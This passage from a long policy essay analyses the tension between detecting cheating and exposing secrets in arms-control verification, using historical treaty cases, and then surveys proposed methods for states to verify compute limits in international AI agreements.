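If A cannot see enough from outside, B can open itself to monitoring. This open deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the same as the one above, but with a higher chance of detection. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

In the first example, B can always expel the inspectors and try to arm in the open, which is worth almost 4 points to it. A deal must leave B at least that much, so A can get at most about 16. Suppose inspections reveal the location of B's command bunkers. If this raises the value to A of attacking from 13 points to 15, a deal can still give A more than an attack would. If it raises the value to 17, A will prefer attacking to any deal that B would accept. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections, and the two states end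 up in the conflict or arms race that both wanted to avoid.

The model's most surprising result is that without the trade-off, if monitoring revealed only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating and however slowly A could respond. If A could see B start to arm immediately, it could respond as effectively as it could have without a deal. A would therefore lose nothing by signing, B would gain no head start, and both would save the cost of arming as long as B complied.

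In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, even certain detection could fail to deter B, because B profited while A still held back. Coe and Vaynman avoid this problem by assuming that each period is short, so B can achieve little before A notices. The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the example where arming gains 16 points, certain detection puts 3.8 points at risk, which outweighs an expected gain of 1.32. But if B's chance of arming successfully within one period were above about 0.26, even certain detection would not deter it.

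The model also assumes that keeping the deal does not weaken A. But A might have closed its weapons laboratories and let its engineers find other work. B would then race against a weaker opponent than it would have faced without an agreement. Under a limit on training runs, perfect monitoring will deter cheating only if a dangerous run takes much longer than A needs to respond and A has kept the chips and staff to do so.

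### Iraq, 1990–2003

The theory predicts that states will make a closed deal if unilateral monitoring is good enough. If it is not, they will make an open deal, as long as inspections do not expose too much. If neither condition holds, they will make no deal. Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions in three settings, beginning with the failed attempt to disarm Iraq.

After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its resolution linked the lifting of economic sanctions to Iraq's disarmament and put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association explains. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and UNSCOM, a UN commission created for the purpose, eliminated most of Iraq's banned weapons capabilities even without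 full Iraqi cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*.

Unilateral monitoring was inadequate. Before the war Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States, and for years afterwards it hid most of its biological one. It also had much to gain by cheating, because it had come close to building a nuclear weapon and still employed the scientists who knew how to build one. The theory therefore rules out a closed deal.

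Open inspections were too dangerous for the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, because the United States was covertly helping his opponents to overthrow him. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. They wanted to question the security organisation that hid the weapons programmes, but it also protected him. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to Saddam's security, and recordings of his meetings show his officials discussing the risk.

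Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide, much as Acheson had expected only a guilty government to object to NATO. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and the United States found no such weapons after it invaded in 2003.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues instead that states often defy threats because they expect punishment even if they comply. The book's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, describes leaders who doubted that anything they did would end the sanctions. In 1991 they secretly destroyed their banned weapons, along with records that could have proved the destruction, and hoped the inspections would soon end. After that they generally admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew. To hide what one laboratory had been used for, they stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built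 a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium.

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had managed Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraq then disclosed everything it feared he would reveal. Officials locked boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. Western governments concluded that Iraq was even better at deception than they had thought. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

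The two accounts partly overlap, because a ruler has little reason to believe promises from a government that is trying to remove him. But Coe and Vaynman go too far when they write that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection. The replica laboratory had nothing to do with Saddam's personal safety. Iraq was hiding evidence of old programmes because it feared punishment for them. Pauly finds the danger to the regime convincing as an explanation mainly from 1998, when Congress made overthrowing Saddam official American policy. An inspection system that protected his secrets might have settled the disputes over palaces, but the United States would also have had to convince him that the sanctions could end.

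### Battleships, armies and aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed at Washington and London, but they never agreed to limit armies or air forces. The theory explains this difference well.

A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could report a new one long before it was ready to fight. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new construction "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought that hardly mattered. The theory predicts a closed deal when unilateral monitoring is this good, and the treaties on large warships did not provide for inspections.

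Armies and aircraft were much harder to assess from abroad. A country with conscription could quickly call up large numbers of men, and a factory that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France believed this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement on land or air forces.

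Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it felt safe only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials did not want Japanese inspectors to learn about the defences of the Philippines. The states reached no deal, as the theory predicts under these conditions.

The British case fits the model imperfectly. Britain had promised in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that inspections would show France that the promise was worthless. The model describes an inspector that might use what it learns against the state it inspects, whereas Britain worried about losing a partner's confidence. In both situations, though, inspection reveals more than whether a state is complying.

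Coe and Vaynman also considered whether the powers had tried to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little sign of this in the negotiating records. The delegates discussed the distinction, but each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

In theory the powers could have limited mechanised armies without inspections by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies would then not have needed to tell a military lorry from a commercial one. But few governments would give up motor transport to make a treaty easier to check.

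### From the freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The proposal called for extensive inspections, which the Soviets rejected. American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either, because Soviet visitors might learn about the design of American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. Yet the officials did not think they could verify the freeze from outside, and the proposal failed, as the theory predicts.

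In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty because its bases there had no comparable secrets, so its objections elsewhere were more than a general dislike of inspectors. The Americans sometimes proposed inspections that they would not have considered safe for themselves, expecting the Soviets to refuse and take the blame.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972 with the ABM Treaty and a temporary limit on launchers for long-range missiles. By then the United States had dropped its demand for inspections because it believed that satellites could see enough. This was a closed deal, as the theory predicts. The negotiators limited silos and submarine launchers instead of the missiles themselves because satellites could reliably count only the silos and submarines.

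Coe and Vaynman say that the launch of American spy satellites made the difference, but better pictures and officials' growing reliance on them probably mattered more. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space since 1960, four years before it proposed the freeze. The strategic balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers of weapons, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. The United States is very unlikely to have signed without good satellites, but comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot show that satellites were enough to produce a deal.

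### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union abolished in the INF Treaty of 1987. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a new missile with several warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new American missiles in response, partly to gain leverage for negotiations, which began in late 1981 according to Brookings (2016). Earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, but the SS-20 and its American counterparts travelled on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night and hide. The theory therefore predicts that the two sides would need an open deal and would reach one only if they found a safe way to inspect.

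The first round of talks broke down in 1983. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to an American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. Soviet officials thought the Americans would use these visits to study the strengths and weaknesses of all their weapons. American officials eventually realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to their own radar, stealth technology and factories. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended abandoning on-site inspections altogether.

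In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans narrowed their demands from letting inspectors visit any factory they chose to having them permanently watch the gates of one production facility on each side. The Soviet factory presented a problem because it also made the SS-25, which the treaty would permit and which had the same first stage as the banned SS-20. The second stages differed in size, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage while the missile was still in its canister. Inspectors could then tell that a missile leaving the factory was not an SS-20 without seeing how it worked. Soviet officials remained wary of the scanner and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

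Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how much they had to lose. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev warned that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, "all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the Soviets had resisted inspections basically to hide their own inadequacies. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were proposing that inspectors go inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted to stop at the gates. The most contentious issue in the last weeks was the Americans' wish to keep some of their own sites off limits.

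The final treaty let inspectors confirm the initial count of missiles, watch their destruction, check that sites had closed, visit declared sites at short notice and monitor the factory gates. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2012).

The scanner is the best evidence for the theory in this case, because it let the inspectors learn what they needed while revealing little else. The contrast between the failed round of talks and the successful one is weaker evidence. The Soviet delegation left in November 1983 because NATO had begun to deploy its missiles, so inspections were not the only reason the first round failed. Several of the articles that Coe and Vaynman cite for American alarm over "anytime, anywhere" access date from 1987, well into the second round. Soviet factories had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but the leadership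 judging the risk had changed, so Gorbachev's political outlook or his trust in Reagan could also explain the Soviet shift.

### Showing less

Governments can sometimes reduce the trade-off by designing instruments that, like the missile scanner, reveal a single fact, or by having a third party inspect both states and report only whether each is complying. A third party works only if both states trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies. The CIA's presence among the inspectors in Iraq set a poor precedent. Better satellites can make some inspections unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to make such agreements more easily with each other, since outsiders can already learn a great deal about them.

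Negotiators can also choose to inspect the places with the fewest other secrets. The 2015 nuclear agreement gave inspectors extensive access to Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants, but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Some critics considered this a serious gap. But access to the bases would also have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack, so Iran might have rejected any agreement that required it.

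Data centres are easy to find but full of secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check the size of a run, a monitor might ask for records of the chips, the connections between them and the work they did. Those records could reveal which sites work for the security services, where the inspected country is short of equipment, and how a leading company trains its models.

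Special chips might be able to prove that a training run stayed within a limit without revealing its details. Daley thinks no one has yet shown that such a system could withstand a determined state. AI also makes leaks harder to contain, because the software used to detect hidden training runs can also be used to infer unexpected things from data that looks harmless. B has to consider both what A could learn from the records today and what A might extract from them with a better model in ten years.

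### How much the trade-off explains

The arms races in the three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off affected some of the largest arms races in history. The figure measures total spending in those settings, not how much arming the trade-off caused. Much of the spending would probably have continued under any agreement the states might have signed. The naval treaties, for example, reduced spending on large warships while other arming went on. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety, so the three are not a random sample of arms races.

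Older scholarship held that domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control. Sceptics in Washington repeatedly argued that the Soviets would cheat and that no practical verification system would catch them. Coe and Vaynman reply that these disputes were so hard to settle because of the trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. If inspections had revealed only cheating, each government could have accepted as many as its most suspicious faction demanded, leaving that faction with no grounds to object.

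This is a good answer to people who object only because they fear cheating, but not to those who dislike the limits themselves. When Melvin Laird's Pentagon held out for four American missile-defence sites to every Soviet one, more inspectors would not have resolved the dispute, because it was over which side would have the advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. But the Soviets would accept only equal numbers, so no such agreement was available.

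Domestic opposition and the fear of spying can also make each other worse. Daley describes how a government that wants to protect its secrets restricts access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement point to this doubt and insist on stricter checks. Those checks would expose more secrets, so the first government becomes more reluctant to allow them.

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) argues that political upheaval in a rival state can make an agreement more likely by making the rival less predictable. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a new leader or a political crisis lowers that estimate to 50%, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring.

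The INF talks fit this pattern. In September 1987, three months before the treaty, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel, still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Verification topped their list of unresolved issues. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in Congress meant for American policy. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped make the treaty possible. But they also made intrusive inspections necessary, so the two governments still had to find inspections that both could safely allow.

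## Telling permitted uses from forbidden ones

How much two governments must show each other depends partly on the technology. Battleships look very different from cargo ships, which helped make the naval treaties easy to check. But a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow anthrax, and an inspector standing beside it may not be able to tell which its owners intend.

Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so knowing that a technology is dual use helps little in judging whether states can limit it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines two more specific properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same production process, where states deploy them, and how fast a state can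 convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

Each property affects one side of the transparency–security trade-off. If military and civilian uses look alike, state A has to inspect state B more closely to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, close inspection also exposes more of B's other secrets. For example, an inspector who checks that a drone factory makes no armed drones will also learn how the factory builds its other drones.

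| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Modest prospects. States rely on intelligence or restrict inspections. Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

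### The evidence for the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They rated each technology high or low on both properties and examined attempts to limit it. Some technologies changed category over time, so there were 29 cases.

Space technology is the most convincing of these cases. In the 1960s American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for any checks there. In the 1970s spacecraft learned to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armies, shipping companies and surveyors came to depend on satellites. Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers failed three times to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. Soviet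 negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much.

The same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987, so hostility alone cannot explain why they failed to reach an agreement on satellites.

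Nuclear technology shows how states can manage when uses are few but hard to tell apart. Inspectors have to go inside an enrichment plant to learn whether it is making reactor fuel or bomb material. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. Inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about a country's tanks. The West Germans also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

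The record is less decisive than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of these, biotechnology, is covered by a treaty banning its use as a weapon, but they count it in their favour because the treaty is so poorly verified. A theory is hard to refute if both a failure to agree and a weak agreement count as support for it.

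### Missiles in silos

Vaynman and Volpe argue that SALT I succeeded in 1972, after the missile freeze had failed in 1964, partly because the missiles had changed. Spy satellites alone cannot explain the difference. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters for spacecraft and long-range missiles and launched both from similar above-ground pads. American intelligence had found the main launch sites by 1962 but could not tell the civilian programme from the military one.

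By the late 1960s the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space rockets grew larger and still launched from a few well-known centres. A 1971 American intelligence estimate easily distinguished the missiles from the space rockets. This change helps explain the agreement, though analysts still needed satellites to see the silos.

The Soviets dug silos to protect their missiles from attack, and this helped American analysts only by accident. States could also deliberately make permitted uses distinguishable from forbidden ones, by agreeing to carry out the permitted activity only in certain places or in a certain way.

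### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, had to cover an industry found in almost every country. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes but is one chemical step away from mustard gas. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A state may hold them for industry, farming, medicine or research, as long as the types and amounts fit that use.

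States declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then visit some of these plants and check them against the declarations. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared.

Managed access keeps inspectors from using such a visit to spy. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all, or to test samples only for the presence of listed chemicals. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

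Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspectors visiting a chemical plant learned little about the rest of a country's forces. Inspections mainly put commercial secrets at risk, and Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect those secrets. Inspectors have a strong record on declared weapons, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Managed access is less proven. Governments have rehearsed it in mock inspections, but no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

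### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans agents according to their purpose, but it still has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. Since 1987 members have also been supposed to exchange information each year on laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many have not done so.

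Chemical inspectors can compare the tonnes of material entering and leaving a plant, but biological inspectors can't do the same, because a few cells in a vial can grow into a large batch within days. Inspectors can't tell what a plant is for from its equipment either. Iraq told UN inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, and when they visited in 1991 they did not establish that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme only in 1995.

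Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe expect both problems in the dead zone. Governments had still signed the ban, partly because some saw little use for the weapons. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. States can ban a weapon they don't much want without being able to check on each other, but few governments have so little interest in AI.

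### What outsiders can see of AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, with any difference hidden in their code, and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that no state will want to let a rival inspect it. They suggest rules on how states use AI instead of limits on what AI states have.

This forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their list excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and stealth, and much of AI belongs in that group. They also assume that an AI treaty would have to separate military from civilian uses, but a limit on the size of all training runs would apply equally to a hospital's model and an army's. Such a limit would restrict civilian uses, as a ban on all motor vehicles would have in the 1930s, but far fewer organisations train the largest models than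 drove lorries then.

Someone checking the cap would need to tell large training runs from everything else a data centre does, including inference (running a finished model to answer questions or do work). AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats compute as the easiest of the three to control because it consists of physical chips that draw electricity and need cooling.

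Chips are also hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest chip patterns. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-speed memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located buildings holding only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

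A could see one of B's data centres and still not know whether it was training a model or simulating the climate. A would need B's help to find out more, and researchers have proposed several ways B could help.

### Counting chips

Most of the other methods depend on an inventory of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes a scheme in which each state first reports its chips. Inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Monitors at the chip factories add each new chip to the inventory. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable than hunting for secret data centres.

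A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms and describes the software version of this one as achievable soon. That version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But the chip has to keep its cryptographic key secret, or another device could answer in its place.

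An inventory shows how much computing power B has and where, but not what B does with it. It also gives A a list of targets, although location checks by server can be vague enough to confirm only the region. Inspectors could start counting almost immediately. Their count would miss chips that B had obtained secretly, and the experience of export controls is discouraging. More than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate reported by Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

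### Declaring training runs

B could also declare each large training run, giving its size, its dates and the chips it used. Governments already know how to collect such reports. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But Ansari points out that these reporting systems rely on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

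Declarations become more useful when A can compare them with the inventory. This method is called compute accounting. Suppose B has ten data centres with 10,000 chips each. Over 90 days they can supply 216 million chip-hours. If a forbidden training run would take 20 million chip-hours, B can prove it has not done one only by accounting for all but 20 million of the total, or about 91%. If the forbidden run would take only 5 million, B must account for nearly 98%.

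The calculation covers all ten sites together because developers are learning to spread one training run across several data centres. It also requires proof of what the chips did during the hours B declares. Even honest declarations reveal how fast B's research is moving and which of its companies are ahead.

### Checking samples of the work

A can test the declarations by having some of the work repeated. During training, B's computers regularly save copies of the unfinished model and record which data they used. B sends A a hash of each record, which is a short string of characters computed from it. The hash does not reveal the record, but it would no longer match if B changed the record later. A then picks some hashes at random, and B sends the matching records to a secure computing centre that both sides trust. The centre repeats that part of the training and reports whether the result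 matches B's records.

A need not check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and A checks *k* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

If one record in every thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching B (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). The number of checks needed does not depend on how many records there are, so the method works as well for a huge data centre as for a small one. However, it can only expose false records, and B might do work that it never records.

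Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to make undeclared work less useful. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record fingerprints of all the traffic, so that B could not secretly send out the results of hidden work. Passive optical splitters would let B see everything the device sends to A. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Somebody would still have to guard the building against other ways of communicating.

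The checks are meant to show A only whether the records are true, but if the shared centre leaks, A could obtain B's models and training data, which are worth far more than anything in the inventory. No two rival states have built such a centre, and repeating AI computations exactly is itself a technical problem.

### Listening to the power supply

Monitoring electricity use is a less intrusive way to check for forbidden work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that a verifier could detect such work this way if a well-resourced state was trying to disguise it, but they thought it might be feasible if the verifier could briefly examine the state's code.

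*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a related idea in a laboratory. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia chip recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current. Software learned the patterns of current that the chip drew while idle or doing permitted inference, then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier classifiers had learned from examples of training, and their detection rate fell as low as 43% against disguises missing from those examples.

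The method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If B secretly trains a model while A is making the recording, the monitor may later fail to flag hidden training. Kimpson also used only one chip and a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate per chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. The test still weakens one of the main reasons for doubting power measurements, and the current reveals much less than a copy of the model would.

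### Checks built into the chips

A chip might keep its own record of its work. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and a hostile owner could interfere with them. A stronger design seals a second chip, the guarantee processor, in an enclosure with the AI chip. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's instructions and data and can certify, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit. If someone breaks the seal, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys or disables the AI chip.

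Even if the certificate revealed nothing else, B would be admitting a device that monitors everything its chips do, and it would worry about hidden weaknesses that could give A access. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on these processors, suggest that each side could make its own version, and the chip would work only when both versions agreed. They also propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored ones.

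Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

Cryptography may help distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones without new chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that that model produced each answer. This would help A confirm that B was running only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on inference checks alone, but explains that they could support a complete pause on training, since any use of the monitored chips other than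 inference would be forbidden. Checking that training stays within a limit is harder but would let some training continue.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and interviews

Inspectors can already visit data centres without new technology. They can count chips, examine seals and cameras, and notice a cable not on the plans. But they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and they may learn a good deal about the site's security and customers. Some rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention would transfer easily. For example, B could cover equipment unrelated to the agreement and let inspectors choose at random which server rooms to inspect.

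People who work on a project may know its purpose, which no sensor can measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends interviews by inspectors and programmes that protect and reward staff who report violations. Both are simple and have precedents. Iraq disclosed much of its hidden weapons work only because Hussein Kamil had defected. To limit leaks, whistleblowers could report privately and only on matters the agreement covers. Whether anyone comes forward depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government that jails its critics can make it safer to stay silent, and it will suspect that interviewers are recruiting spies.

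### Where the studies agree and differ

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers: features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each might detect a violation on its own, so B would have to defeat all six. They consider the three human layers the most readily available and expect that states could get around the technical ones until research advances considerably.

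The Oxford, MIRI and six-layers studies agree that chips are the best thing to monitor, that states should combine several methods, and that most of the technical ones need years of work. Their agreement is less convincing because the groups overlap. Aaron Scher of MIRI and Miles Brundage, who contributed to the six-layers study, both co-wrote the Oxford report.

Scher and Thiergart think that governments with enough political will could verify many agreements very soon by giving inspectors more access wherever the technology is missing. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think some other agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project, are verifiable today. The disagreement is partly political. Letting a rival's inspectors live in a data centre is technically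 possible, but Harack and colleagues assume that states will insist on protecting their secrets.

The studies also draw the boundary in different places. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their system has to cover small sites too. Scher and Thiergart also think monitors may have to watch fairly small sites. If small sites do need monitoring, the number of places to inspect rises sharply.

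The laboratory results of 2026 have not settled these disputes, because none of the experiments involved one state checking another. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, reviewed the options for the two main rivals. It concluded that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries would take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

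### Whether anyone can count AI

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general capability and that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error. A model can switch from legal work to fraud without any change that an inventory would show. They add that an open society would obey the rules while China broke them. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the part of the article containing the category argument.)

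Counting chips cannot show whether B's model is helping its doctors or its hackers, so a treaty against "military AI" would be close to unverifiable. Harack and colleagues similarly expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. But rules that limit the size of a training run, or require certain tests before it, apply before anyone uses the model, so A can check compliance without knowing what the model will later be used for.

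Dodge and Hochberg also recommend that the United States deny China advanced chips, software and talent, which assumes that governments can keep track of chips. They acknowledge that current controls leak and want stricter ones. If those could work, similar tracking could support a treaty. When export controls leak, however, the United States loses part of its lead but is free to keep building, whereas under a treaty with a leaking inventory it would have limited itself as well.

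### When the forbidden run gets smaller

Compute limits also weaken over time. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so a cap that stops a dangerous model this year may permit an equally dangerous one in three years. Developers can improve an existing model with smaller training runs or by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A finished model is a file, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

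In the accounting example, a forbidden run of 20 million chip-hours would keep about 9,300 chips busy for 90 days. A secret building that holds that many chips is already near the smallest that satellites reliably find. Once the run takes only 5 million chip-hours, about 2,300 chips will be enough, and B could put them in many more ordinary buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the forbidden run shrinks. The other two remain effective for smaller runs, because monitors watch each known chip individually and only a few factories make new ones. If states tracked all production from the day an agreement began, the only hidden chips would be those concealed beforehand. This favours starting a register early, even before governments decide what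 to limit.

Large data centres also still matter as training becomes more efficient. If a better method lets B train today's best model on fewer chips, B can usually train an even better model by using that method on all its chips. A cap can therefore slow the most advanced work while older capabilities spread. Aarne and Petrie expect states to review the thresholds regularly and renegotiate them.

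However, each lower threshold covers more sites. A limit that first applied to a few companies might later reach universities, hospitals and small firms, and inspectors would see more of the economy. AI would be closer to the dead zone than it was when the agreement began. Ansari adds that chip production may not stay so concentrated, and that the stronger mechanisms need about as many years to develop as remain before it spreads.

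## How much verification is enough

However carefully two rivals monitor each other, either may miss a small data centre, a vial of bacteria or a few hidden warheads. Scientists can estimate how likely a violation of a given size is to escape notice. Governments then have to decide whether to accept that risk. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how much verification would be enough for a ban on underground nuclear tests.

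### Earthquakes and explosions

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had created public pressure for a ban. Monitors could easily detect explosions in the air or the ocean. Underground, however, a deep enough explosion releases no debris, and a distant observer can detect it only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace the argument that followed. (A CTBT is a comprehensive test ban treaty, one that covers every kind of nuclear test.)

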